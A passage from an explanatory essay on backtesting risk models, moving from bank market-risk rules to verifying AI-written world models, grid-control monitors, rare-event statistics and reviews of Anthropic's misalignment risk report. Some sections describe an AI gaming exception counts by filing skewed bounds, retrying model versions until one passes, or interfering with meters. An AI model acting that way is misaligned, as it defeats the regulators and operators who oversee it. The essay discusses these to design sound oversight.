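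American regulators first proposed the change in 2023. After a backlash from banks, they published a new version on March 19, 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) said that expected shortfall "better accounts for tail risk" than VaR, and that the standardised approach would provide a credible fallback. Desks would use that approach by default. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), they would need prior approval to use a model and would have to pass quarterly tests.

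The American version of the attribution test is easier than the Basel one. According to LSEG's *Regulators reassessing the FRTB Internal Models Approach*, failures would have no automatic consequences for three years, and regulators would drop the Spearman correlation.

The grace period is reasonable for a test that few banks have run in earnest, and it would let supervisors see whether well-hedged desks do fail too often. Dropping the correlation test is harder to defend. If a risk model's daily results had the right distribution but no relationship to what the desk earned that day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, at the Basel thresholds, would put the model in the green zone in about three quarters of years and in the red zone in about one in twenty. The correlation test would fail it immediately. No bank would build such a model on purpose, but a model that misses much of what moves a desk's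 daily results has the same problem to a lesser degree.

The public could comment until June 18 (Federal Reserve, *Regulatory Capital Rule*). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote on the final rule by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). The Federal Reserve then scheduled the vote for December 10, Gayed (2026) reported on December 6 in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. As of December 6, the United States had no final rule, and American banks were still using VaR and stressed VaR.

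The European Commission has postponed the rules twice, most recently in June 2025, when it moved the start to January 1, 2027. In November 2025 it consulted on relief to limit the increase in banks' capital requirements during the first three years. Its main concern was that European banks would face higher requirements than their American competitors.

The PRA delayed the British rules to 2028 to align with other jurisdictions, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026). In June 2026, the PRA proposed extending the monitoring period for the attribution test from one year to three and changing the treatment of risks with limited trading data.

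### The industry's case and the supervisors'

Banks have objected to the overall amount of capital as well as to the tests. *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026), by the derivatives industry body ISDA, argues that regulators should look at the combined effect of the capital requirements. For most of the largest American banks, the requirement that sets their minimum capital would for the first time include operational risk (losses from failures such as fraud or system faults) and changes in the credit quality of derivatives counterparties. These would add to the market risk charge, the surcharge for large banks and the yearly stress test. A trading desk that has to support all these requirements may quote worse prices or trade less.

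Uncertainty also makes it harder to invest in models. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that the proposal had no implementation deadline, which left risk teams struggling to secure money and staff. A bank that doesn't know when a test will start, or which version will apply, has good reason to settle for the standardised approach.

Supervisors argue that the old system relied too much on a single figure from a single model. They can now withdraw approval from one bad desk instead of the whole bank, which makes the threat of withdrawal easier to carry out. The threat's effect still depends on the standardised approach requiring more capital. Supervisors also accept some of the industry's criticism. At its March meeting, the Federal Reserve Board heard that parts of the post-crisis rules "may warrant recalibration" almost two decades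 after the crisis (*Open Board Meeting Transcript*, 2026).

American regulators have proposed allowing banks to use internal models only for market risk, not for credit risk, which ISDA calls a departure from other Basel jurisdictions. Market risk is easier to backtest because a trading desk produces a result every day, while a loan may take years to default.

The industry is right that the attribution test can fail good desks, and a three-year trial is a sensible way to find out how often. But during the trial, the exception count would be the only outcome test with automatic consequences for a desk. If the final American rule keeps the Basel limits, a desk whose VaR is 19% too low would have about an 88% chance of passing that test in all three years.

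## Could the same kind of check discipline a world model written by an AI?

A bank's VaR model describes how markets might change the value of its positions, and the bank's capital is adequate only if that description is roughly right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should come with a mathematical guarantee based on a similar description of the wider world. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or its chance of failing to do so is below a stated limit.

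The guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Suppose an AI controls a power grid, and a verifier proves that the AI will never overload a power line. If the world model leaves out the fact that lines can carry less power in hot weather, a line may overload on a hot day even though the proof is valid.

Engineers already write world models for aircraft controllers by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will always work for systems that deal with human users or the world economy. They suggest, among other options, having large language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code where some events occur at random with stated probabilities. They name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges for this approach.

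### How researchers would validate the model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Code written by an AI could fall at several points on this scale, depending on how thoroughly people check it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to include its own uncertainty. Where it can't predict what people will do, it can include a range of possible behaviour, which the proof must then cover in full.

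After deployment, a monitor also compares the model's predictions with what happens and disables the AI if they diverge. A trustworthy backup then takes over, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't safely be switched off without a replacement. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

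They give a simple formula for what a proof is worth when the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps should be safe throughout with at least this probability:

$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 1% a day, the guaranteed probability is 93% over a week, 40% over 90 days and less than 3% over a year. Someone still has to estimate ε, and a backtest is one way to do that.

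### The critics' case

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain bugs but proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

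Dickson adds that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed starting measurements of the body, which nobody can make. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that biologists know little about what human RNA does.

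Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter answered that proving a program does what its owner wants is feasible, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a model of everything else it might affect.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is the weakest part of their case, because a plan can succeed if the planner is right about the few things it depends on, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

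Dickson seems right about open-ended harms such as new pathogens. But Dickson accepts that guarantees about rough approximations over short periods may be possible, and these would be useful for some systems. VaR is an approximation of this kind, and supervisors can measure how rough it is.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands in 2026

The main public attempt to build these tools is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could run systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees.

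In November 2025 the agency abandoned an £18 million plan to fund a machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team was meant to develop were likely to arrive without it. The agency also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects. The method suits software better than physical systems because code is already symbolic.

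The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out its current plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan still includes a monitor that checks observations against the world model, and it lists energy dispatch (deciding which power stations run and when) as a possible application. Ammann writes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme ends in late 2027, so it is unlikely to produce a multi-year record for an AI-written model of a physical system.

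### A backtest for an AI that runs a power grid

Suppose an AI decides each evening which power stations and batteries will run on a regional grid the next day. Supply has to match demand from minute to minute, so the plan includes a reserve that can start quickly. For one day, the world model gives at most a 1% chance that the shortfall will exceed 400 megawatts (MW). The verifier proves that a 400 MW reserve will prevent a blackout if the shortfall is no more than 400 MW.

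A day with a larger shortfall is an exception. A 1% daily bound allows three or four exceptions a year, so the grid operator keeps a separate emergency reserve that the AI can't use. With that reserve, an exception costs money but does not cause a blackout. Reserve is expensive, so a bound that is too low saves money, just as a low VaR reduces the capital a bank must hold.

The system must commit to its forecast in advance, so it files its plan, its bound and a copy of the world model's code with the regulator by six each evening. If it files late, the day counts as an exception, as a missing VaR figure does under the Basel rules.

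The operator's meters then record the largest shortfall of the day. Neither the AI nor its developer can alter the readings, and the regulator has defined in advance how to calculate a shortfall.

A grid runs every day, so the count covers 365 days instead of 250. Under the Basel Committee's rule for setting the zones, yellow then begins at seven exceptions and red at thirteen. The table shows how often a model would fall in each zone if exceptions were independent.

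| True daily chance of an exception | Average exceptions a year | Green (0 to 6) | Yellow (7 to 12) | Red (13 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 7.3 | 40.4% | 56.2% | 3.4% |
| 3% | 11.0 | 7.8% | 61.8% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 18.3 | 0.1% | 7.7% | 92.2% |

As with 250 days, the test misses many models that are wrong by a factor of two but catches most that are wrong by a factor of five.

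In the green zone, the regulator renews the AI's approval for another three months. In the yellow zone, the AI has to hold extra reserve. The Basel Committee's method for calculating the increase, which assumes normally distributed errors, gives about 12% more reserve at seven exceptions and 26% more at twelve. In the red zone, a conventional scheduling program takes over the grid from the AI, under human supervision and with a fixed reserve of 700 MW. This arrangement is wasteful but doesn't depend on the AI's world model. The operator should run the grid this way for a day every month so that the staff remember how to do it.

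Suppose the AI has eight exceptions in its first year. An accurate model would have eight or more in 3% of years, while a model with a true exception rate of 2% would have that many in 45% of years. The operator therefore raises the reserve on a 400 MW day to about 462 MW, and the developer has to explain each exception. Even if the developer shows that a faulty weather feed caused five of them, the regulator should keep the extra reserve until the feed works, because the grid needs protection from errors whether they come from the data or the code.

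The yearly count reacts slowly, since a model with a true exception rate of 5% takes 260 days on average to reach thirteen exceptions. The regulator could add a rule that three exceptions within seven days also trigger the fallback. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model would trigger it this way about once in two centuries.

Moving straight to the fallback in the red zone also deters gross understatement better than a capped multiplier does. An AI that halved its bound would soon lose control of the grid, so its developer would gain little from the understatement. This deterrent fails if the fallback is so expensive or unreliable that the regulator is unwilling to use it.

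### What the regulator can do with code

An AI-written world model is easier to check than a bank's risk model in one respect. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, notes that when a language model writes the world model as code, others can inspect the code, rerun it exactly and verify it separately from the AI that wrote it.

The regulator could therefore copy the profit and loss attribution test by putting the day's actual weather and demand into the filed code and comparing the calculated flow on each power line with the metered flow. A large difference means the code describes the grid badly. If the flows match but exceptions are still too common, the fault is more likely in the model's forecasts of weather or demand. This comparison uses every line every day, so it can find some faults long before the exception count does.

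### Many variables instead of one loss

A bank can add up the results of all its positions in dollars. A grid has no such total, because a spare 50 MW in one town doesn't help if the line to another town is overloaded. If the regulator backtests ten accurate, independent bounds and keeps a separate count for each, the chance that at least one leaves the green zone in a year is 55%. The regulator could instead record one exception whenever any of the ten bounds fails, and require the AI to keep the chance of such an exception below 1%. This would restore a single count, but the bounds would have to be wider and the grid would have to hold more reserve.

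Averaging accuracy over all the variables would be worse, as experiments with games show. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini write the rules of a small chess-like game as code, which a planning program then used to choose its moves. The written instructions left out the rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches its maximum length. This rule decided only 2.5% of games between players who moved at random, but about half of the games between competent players.

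The test accepted a model if it predicted every move correctly in about 40 random games. If a rule decides a share *r* of games, the chance that it decides none of the *N* games in a sample is $(1-r)^N$, which is about 36% here. In twenty attempts, nine models passed, and the missing rule had not decided any of the games used to test them. When the planner used these models against an opponent with the correct rules, it scored 34.5%, counting a draw as half a win. With equally good models on both sides, the score was about 50%.

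In a related experiment, a hand-written model without the rule scored 40.4%, although it was right about more than 98% of the positions that its planner considered. The few errors that decided games had little effect on the average over all positions.

The results were much better when the AI had complete instructions. All twenty models passed the test and scored 47.1% in play. For noughts and crosses, Aguilar Martín checked an AI-written model against all 5,478 positions that can occur and found no errors that would affect play. AI systems can evidently translate known rules into accurate code. But the AI did not work out the missing rule from examples, even when it received more of them. GPT-5.4-mini is no longer a leading model, and a stronger one might do better, but no person or AI can learn a rule from examples in which it never appears.

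### Forecasts that depend on the AI's own actions

The random games were a poor test because a competent player reaches different positions. A power grid has the same problem, because past data come from human operators who kept lines well below their limits. An AI that saves money by running lines closer to those limits depends on parts of the world model that the old data hardly test. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning programs before anyone runs them, kept failed runs in its training data for a similar reason. A model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the most important to recognise during a search.

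The planner also tends to choose plans whose reserve needs the model underestimates. Suppose the AI compares 100 plans that all need 400 MW of reserve, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 MW. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 350 MW on average. An AI that picks the plan with the lowest estimate will therefore hold about 50 MW too little, even though the model is right on average.

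A live backtest has an advantage here because it scores the plans the AI actually chooses. In another of Aguilar Martín's experiments, which used a game designed to fool the test, a faulty model passed a check on 2,000 randomly played games. Replacing just one of them with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

But the live record provides little evidence about plans that the AI rejected. If the model wrongly treats a safe plan as dangerous, nobody finds out. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using a strategy game to study forecasts about cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see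 what follows. A grid operator can't rerun a day with a different plan, but it could choose at random between two plans that the AI rates as equally safe, which would at least test the model on a wider range of actions.

Human intervention also complicates the count. Suppose staff see trouble coming at noon and start another power station, which cuts the shortfall from 450 MW to 350 MW. A bank can work out what it would have lost with its positions unchanged because its own trades usually have little effect on market prices. A grid operator needs a model to calculate what would have happened without the intervention, perhaps the same model that is being tested. The simplest solution is to count every emergency intervention as an exception, which is strict but hard to manipulate. The operator would have to make sure that this doesn't discourage staff from intervening.

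### Conditions that change after deployment

Banks' models failed in 2008 and 2020 because markets changed. An AI system can also cause the change that makes the world model wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so that a good safety record stops being a reliable guide. On the grid, an AI acting on the world model might make electricity cheap at night, and the model would then be wrong if thousands of car owners responded by charging at the same hour.

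A grid regulator should be slower to excuse exceptions after such a change than bank supervisors were in 2020. Raising a bank's capital requirement in a crisis may reduce lending, but extra reserve on an unpredictable grid helps immediately. Returning control to the fallback is also reasonable when conditions no longer resemble those in which the AI was approved.

### Revisions and an author who can fit the test

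Banks revise their models too, but an AI could rewrite a world model every day. Restarting the exception count with each version would make it almost useless, because a version that lasts 30 days has a 74% chance of no exceptions if its true exception rate is 1%, and a 40% chance if the rate is 3%. The count should therefore cover the whole system that produces the bounds, including the AI that writes the code, and carry over from one version to the next. The drawback is that a repaired model inherits the exceptions of the faulty one. The regulator could address this by accepting separate bounds from a new version for a few months while the old one stays in control, although those bounds would cover only plans chosen with the old version.

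An author that can produce many versions of a model can keep trying until one passes. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a system in which language models write world models of games, uses a similar loop to repair code. It runs the world model on validation data, shows the language model up to 20 errors and asks for a correction, up to three times. This is sensible, but the validation data are then no longer an independent test.

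The same problem arises with a backtest on past data. A grid model with a true exception rate of 3% has a 7.8% chance of a green year. An author who tries 20 such models on the same year has about an 80% chance of finding one that passes, if their errors are independent. In practice the errors would overlap, so the chance would be lower. The regulator should therefore count only forecasts filed before the outcome, because the author can't fit a model to shortfalls that haven't happened yet.

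Even then, bad bounds can produce the right number of exceptions. An AI could file a bound of 10,000 MW on 99 days and zero on the hundredth, and it would have exceptions on about 1% of days. The cost of reserve discourages this extreme version, but milder ones could still be worthwhile. The dynamic quantile test would detect the trick, because the filed bound would predict which days are exceptions.

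Unlike a bank, an AI owns no capital, so any penalty has to fall on the developer or the grid operator. Developers could respond by training the AI to have fewer exceptions, but this would reward anything that lowers the count, which could include interfering with the meters. Keeping the meters out of the AI's reach therefore matters more than independent record-keeping does at a bank.

### How well do AI systems forecast?

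AI forecasting has improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that models from 2023 were often overconfident and about as good as random guessing. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were roughly level with professionals, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a report on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

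The contest compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots were 20 points behind, roughly like giving the actual outcome a 41% chance when the professionals gave it 50%. They were 1.25 points behind in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 points behind in the summer, and neither gap was statistically significant. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind. A regulator therefore can't assume that a given AI forecasts as well as the best ones.

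In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the same benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. Some of the measured skill may therefore come from the markets.

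For a safety bound, calibration matters more than rank. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that adjusting bots' probabilities with a fitted curve improved their Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The original probabilities were therefore systematically off, and past outcomes helped correct them. A grid operator could adjust an AI's bounds in the same way.

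Good calibration in one field may not carry over to another. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One surprise of this kind proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters struggle when a field changes quickly.

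Forecasting contests are also a weak test of a 1% bound. If one team says 1% whenever the true chance is 3%, and another correctly says 3%, the first team scores only about 1.3 points lower per question on the Metaculus scale. That is about the same as the gap in the spring of 2026, which was too small to be significant. A year of daily forecasts on the grid would be a better test, since a model with that error has a 92% chance of leaving the green zone.

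## How rare can an event be before counting outcomes fails, and what can be checked instead?

A year of records was enough to test the grid model's daily bound because the bound could fail three or four times a year without harm. Suppose the regulator is worried about a blackout of the whole region, and the world model estimates the chance at 0.1% a year, or once in 1,000 years. If this is right, the chance of a year without a blackout is 99.9%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 99%, so a year without one does little to show which figure is right.

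### Power depends on the expected count

Write *n* for the number of trials (days, hours or years) and *p* for the claimed probability of the event in each. The binomial formula for exactly *k* events simplifies when *p* is small:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\;\approx\;\frac{(np)^k}{k!}\,e^{-np}$$

The simplification works because the number of ways to choose *k* trials is close to $n^k/k!$ when *n* is much larger than *k*, and $(1-p)^{n-k}$ is close to $e^{-np}$. The simplified formula contains *n* and *p* only as their product, the expected count. Two tests with the same expected count and the same cut-off therefore have the same rate of false alarms and the same power, even if they cover very different lengths of time.

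The traffic-light test has an expected count of 2.5 exceptions and, with a cut-off of five, misses a doubled exception rate 44% of the time. If an event is claimed to happen once in 1,000 years, it takes 2,500 years of records to reach the same expected count, and the test would then miss a doubled rate just as often.

Larger errors take less data to detect. The table shows the expected count at which a test has an 80% chance of detecting an error, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

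| True rate, as a multiple of the claim | Expected count needed | Years needed for a claim of once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 9,100 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 16 |

The last row shows why counting is still useful when events are rare. If the event actually happens once a decade, it will probably occur within 16 years, and one occurrence is then strong evidence against the claim. But no institution has long enough records to distinguish a 1,000-year event from a 300-year one, and the grid itself would change over such a period.

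### What a clean record proves

Often the record contains no events at all. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, and the usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials contain no events, the event rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. A single event raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*n*.

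A bank with no exceptions in 250 days has an upper bound of 1.2%, so even a perfect year doesn't quite establish 99% coverage. That takes 299 days. For rarer events the requirement soon becomes absurd:

| Claim | Time for an expected count of 2.5 | Clean record needed for 95% confidence | Expected count in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a day (trading days) | 1 year | 1.2 years | 25 |
| 0.1% a year | 2,500 years | 3,000 years | 0.01 |
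| One in a billion an hour | 285,000 years | 342,000 years | 0.00009 |

Banks, software engineers and makers of self-driving cars have all made claims that were too strong for the available records.

### Banks and the worst year in a thousand

The Basel rules of 2004 let banks model their operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The capital they held against this risk had to cover losses in 99.9% of years. Banks generally needed only five years of their own loss data, so they couldn't test that capital figure by counting the years in which losses exceeded it. Even ten years would be too few, because ten years without such a loss have a 99% chance if the model is right and a 90% chance if the yearly risk of exceeding the capital is ten times higher.

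Suppose a bank has 100 operational losses a year, and one loss in 500 exceeds $20 million. A thousand years would contain 100,000 losses, and most of the worst year's total would come from the largest of them. The bank therefore needs to estimate the size of a one-in-100,000 loss, which is 200 times rarer than a loss above $20 million, and it can only do so by extrapolating from smaller losses.

If large losses follow a power law with exponent α, a loss that is 200 times rarer is $200^{1/\alpha}$ times larger. With an α of 1.5, the rarer loss is about $680 million. But if the bank estimates α from the 50 largest losses of the last five years, the standard error is about 0.2. An α of 1.7 gives a loss of $450 million, and an α of 1.3 gives $1.2 billion. Both values of α fit the data about equally well, and the bank gains from choosing the one that gives the smaller loss.

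The power law itself may also be wrong, since the largest losses can come from a source that hardly appears in earlier records. In 2014 Bank of America agreed to a $16.65 billion settlement with the US Justice Department over mortgage securities, and nobody could have predicted a sum of that size from the bank's ordinary frauds and processing errors.

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed dropping banks' internal models for operational risk, and in 2017 it did. It objected that the models were too complex and that modelling practices varied too much for anyone to compare the results. Such variation is to be expected when outcomes can't show which practice is wrong. The replacement formula is crude, but supervisors can check its inputs, which are a bank's income and, in most countries, its average losses over the past ten years.

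Loans to large companies, banks and governments raise the same problem, because few of these borrowers ever default. Suppose a bank has lent to 100 of them for ten years without a default. These 1,000 borrower-years give an upper bound of 0.3% a year on the default rate, ten times the 0.03% that the 2004 rules allowed a bank to assume for its safest companies. The bank would need 100 years without a default to confirm 0.03%. Even this is optimistic, because defaults cluster in recessions. If borrowers default only in a severe recession and the ten years did not include one, the bank has learned almost nothing about how many would default in one.

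Under the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, banks may still estimate how often large companies and other banks default, subject to a minimum of 0.05%, but they may no longer estimate how much they would lose from a default.

### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Aircraft makers faced a stricter standard. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they did their earlier work on the subject because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours.

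Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could establish such a figure. Direct testing takes too long. Running 10,000 copies day and night would reduce the 342,000 years in the table to 34, and any change to the program would mean starting the test again.

They also rejected reliability growth models, which measure how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix faults and project that trend forward. As a program improves, it produces fewer failures from which to estimate the trend. Adams (1984) found that about a third of the faults in IBM's large programs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. That is one failure in 44 million hours, so even one such fault causes failures at more than 20 times the rate allowed by a limit of one per billion hours.

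Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely, and the program then runs for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *s* hours is:

$$P(\text{no failure for } s \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

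A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An assessor needs about a billion hours without failure to believe that the program's chance of failing in the next hour is one in a billion. An assessor who believes this after a few thousand hours must have been almost convinced before the test began.

Regulators approved such systems anyway. The Airbus A320 depended on digital flight controls, and *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The certificate rested on a judgement about how carefully the makers had worked. This may well have been reasonable, but nobody had measured a failure rate.

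Many systems need much less. If a shutdown system may fail on one demand in 1,000, 3,000 realistic tests without a failure are enough, which a laboratory can run. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that scientific evidence can justify "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure reliability where they can, because if they only follow a standard, they may miss risks they could have reduced.

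### Self-driving cars before and after release

Cars drive enough miles that deaths can be counted, though slowly. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safer than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

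Even if nobody dies, that shows only that the cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. If they are really 20% safer, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars were safe before they went on sale.

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With three events, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's crash rate is about a seventh of the human rate, so luck cannot plausibly explain the difference.

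The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo chose the method, and the human figures come from police reports, which miss some crashes and so probably make human drivers look better than they are. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Still, these weaknesses are too small to close the gap on the streets where the cars drive.

At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires. One death, whoever caused it, would raise the upper bound on its death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and doesn't report deaths separately. If its true rate is a fifth of the national one, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing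 that it is safer.

Kalra and Paddock were right that this evidence could not exist before release, and Waymo collected it by carrying passengers. That was acceptable because one faulty car can kill only a few people, and the company could expand gradually and stop if crashes mounted. A developer can't use the same approach for a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

### The risk of an AI catastrophe

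In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models (ones with aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. No such catastrophe had happened, but the absence of past cases is very weak evidence of low risk. By the rule of three, one year without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of about three catastrophes a year.

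Anthropic therefore relied on indirect evidence. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, and that experience with earlier models was reassuring. It also argued that its tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if the tests had missed it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.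 Unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Whether an assessment can detect high risk depends on its statistical power. Suppose an assessment would find "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially put the chance of high risk at 10% should lower it only to 8.6% after a "low risk" finding. These figures are invented, and the difficulty is that nobody knows the real ones. For the traffic-light test, a bank supervisor can look up how often it fails to flag a model with 97% coverage.

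The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had much more access for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An argument based on limited capabilities weakens with each new model.

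Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. This seems the right priority, because a backtest, or any substitute for one, can only help if the claim is specific enough to be wrong.

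### Extrapolating from milder events

When an event is too rare to count, a bank can test its VaR at a lower confidence level and project the result to the higher one. At 95%, for example, an accurate model averages 12.5 exceptions a year, but projecting from there to 99.9% depends on the shape of the tail. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99.9% VaR is 1.9 times the 95% VaR. If they follow Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, it is 3.4 times. Extreme value theory narrows the choice of tail shape, because beyond a high enough threshold most distributions resemble one family of curves. But the bank still has to estimate which curve in the family applies, and nobody knows in advance how high the threshold must be.

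The same process must also produce both the mild and the severe events. The trader in the earlier example, who sells crash insurance, cannot use the days without a crash to estimate how bad a crash would be.

Waymo's data show how the link can change. It would be natural to take the fall in crashes that set off an airbag, 82%, and assume that deaths have fallen as much. But the reduction varies greatly by type of crash:

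| Crashes with an airbag deployment | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 241 | 12 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 |

Head-on crashes are unusually deadly, and they make up about 3% of the human total and 11% of Waymo's. A crash that sets off an airbag could therefore be more likely to kill someone when a Waymo car is involved, but it could also be less likely, because Waymo cars obey speed limits. We can't tell which from the ratio of deaths to airbag deployments among human drivers. The 95% fall in serious injuries is better evidence about deaths than the airbag figure, because a serious injury is closer to a death than an airbag deployment is.

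### Near misses

The nuclear industry has made the most systematic use of near misses. In 1975 the US government's *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Engineers calculated this by tracing the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown and multiplying the probabilities of the failures in each one. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

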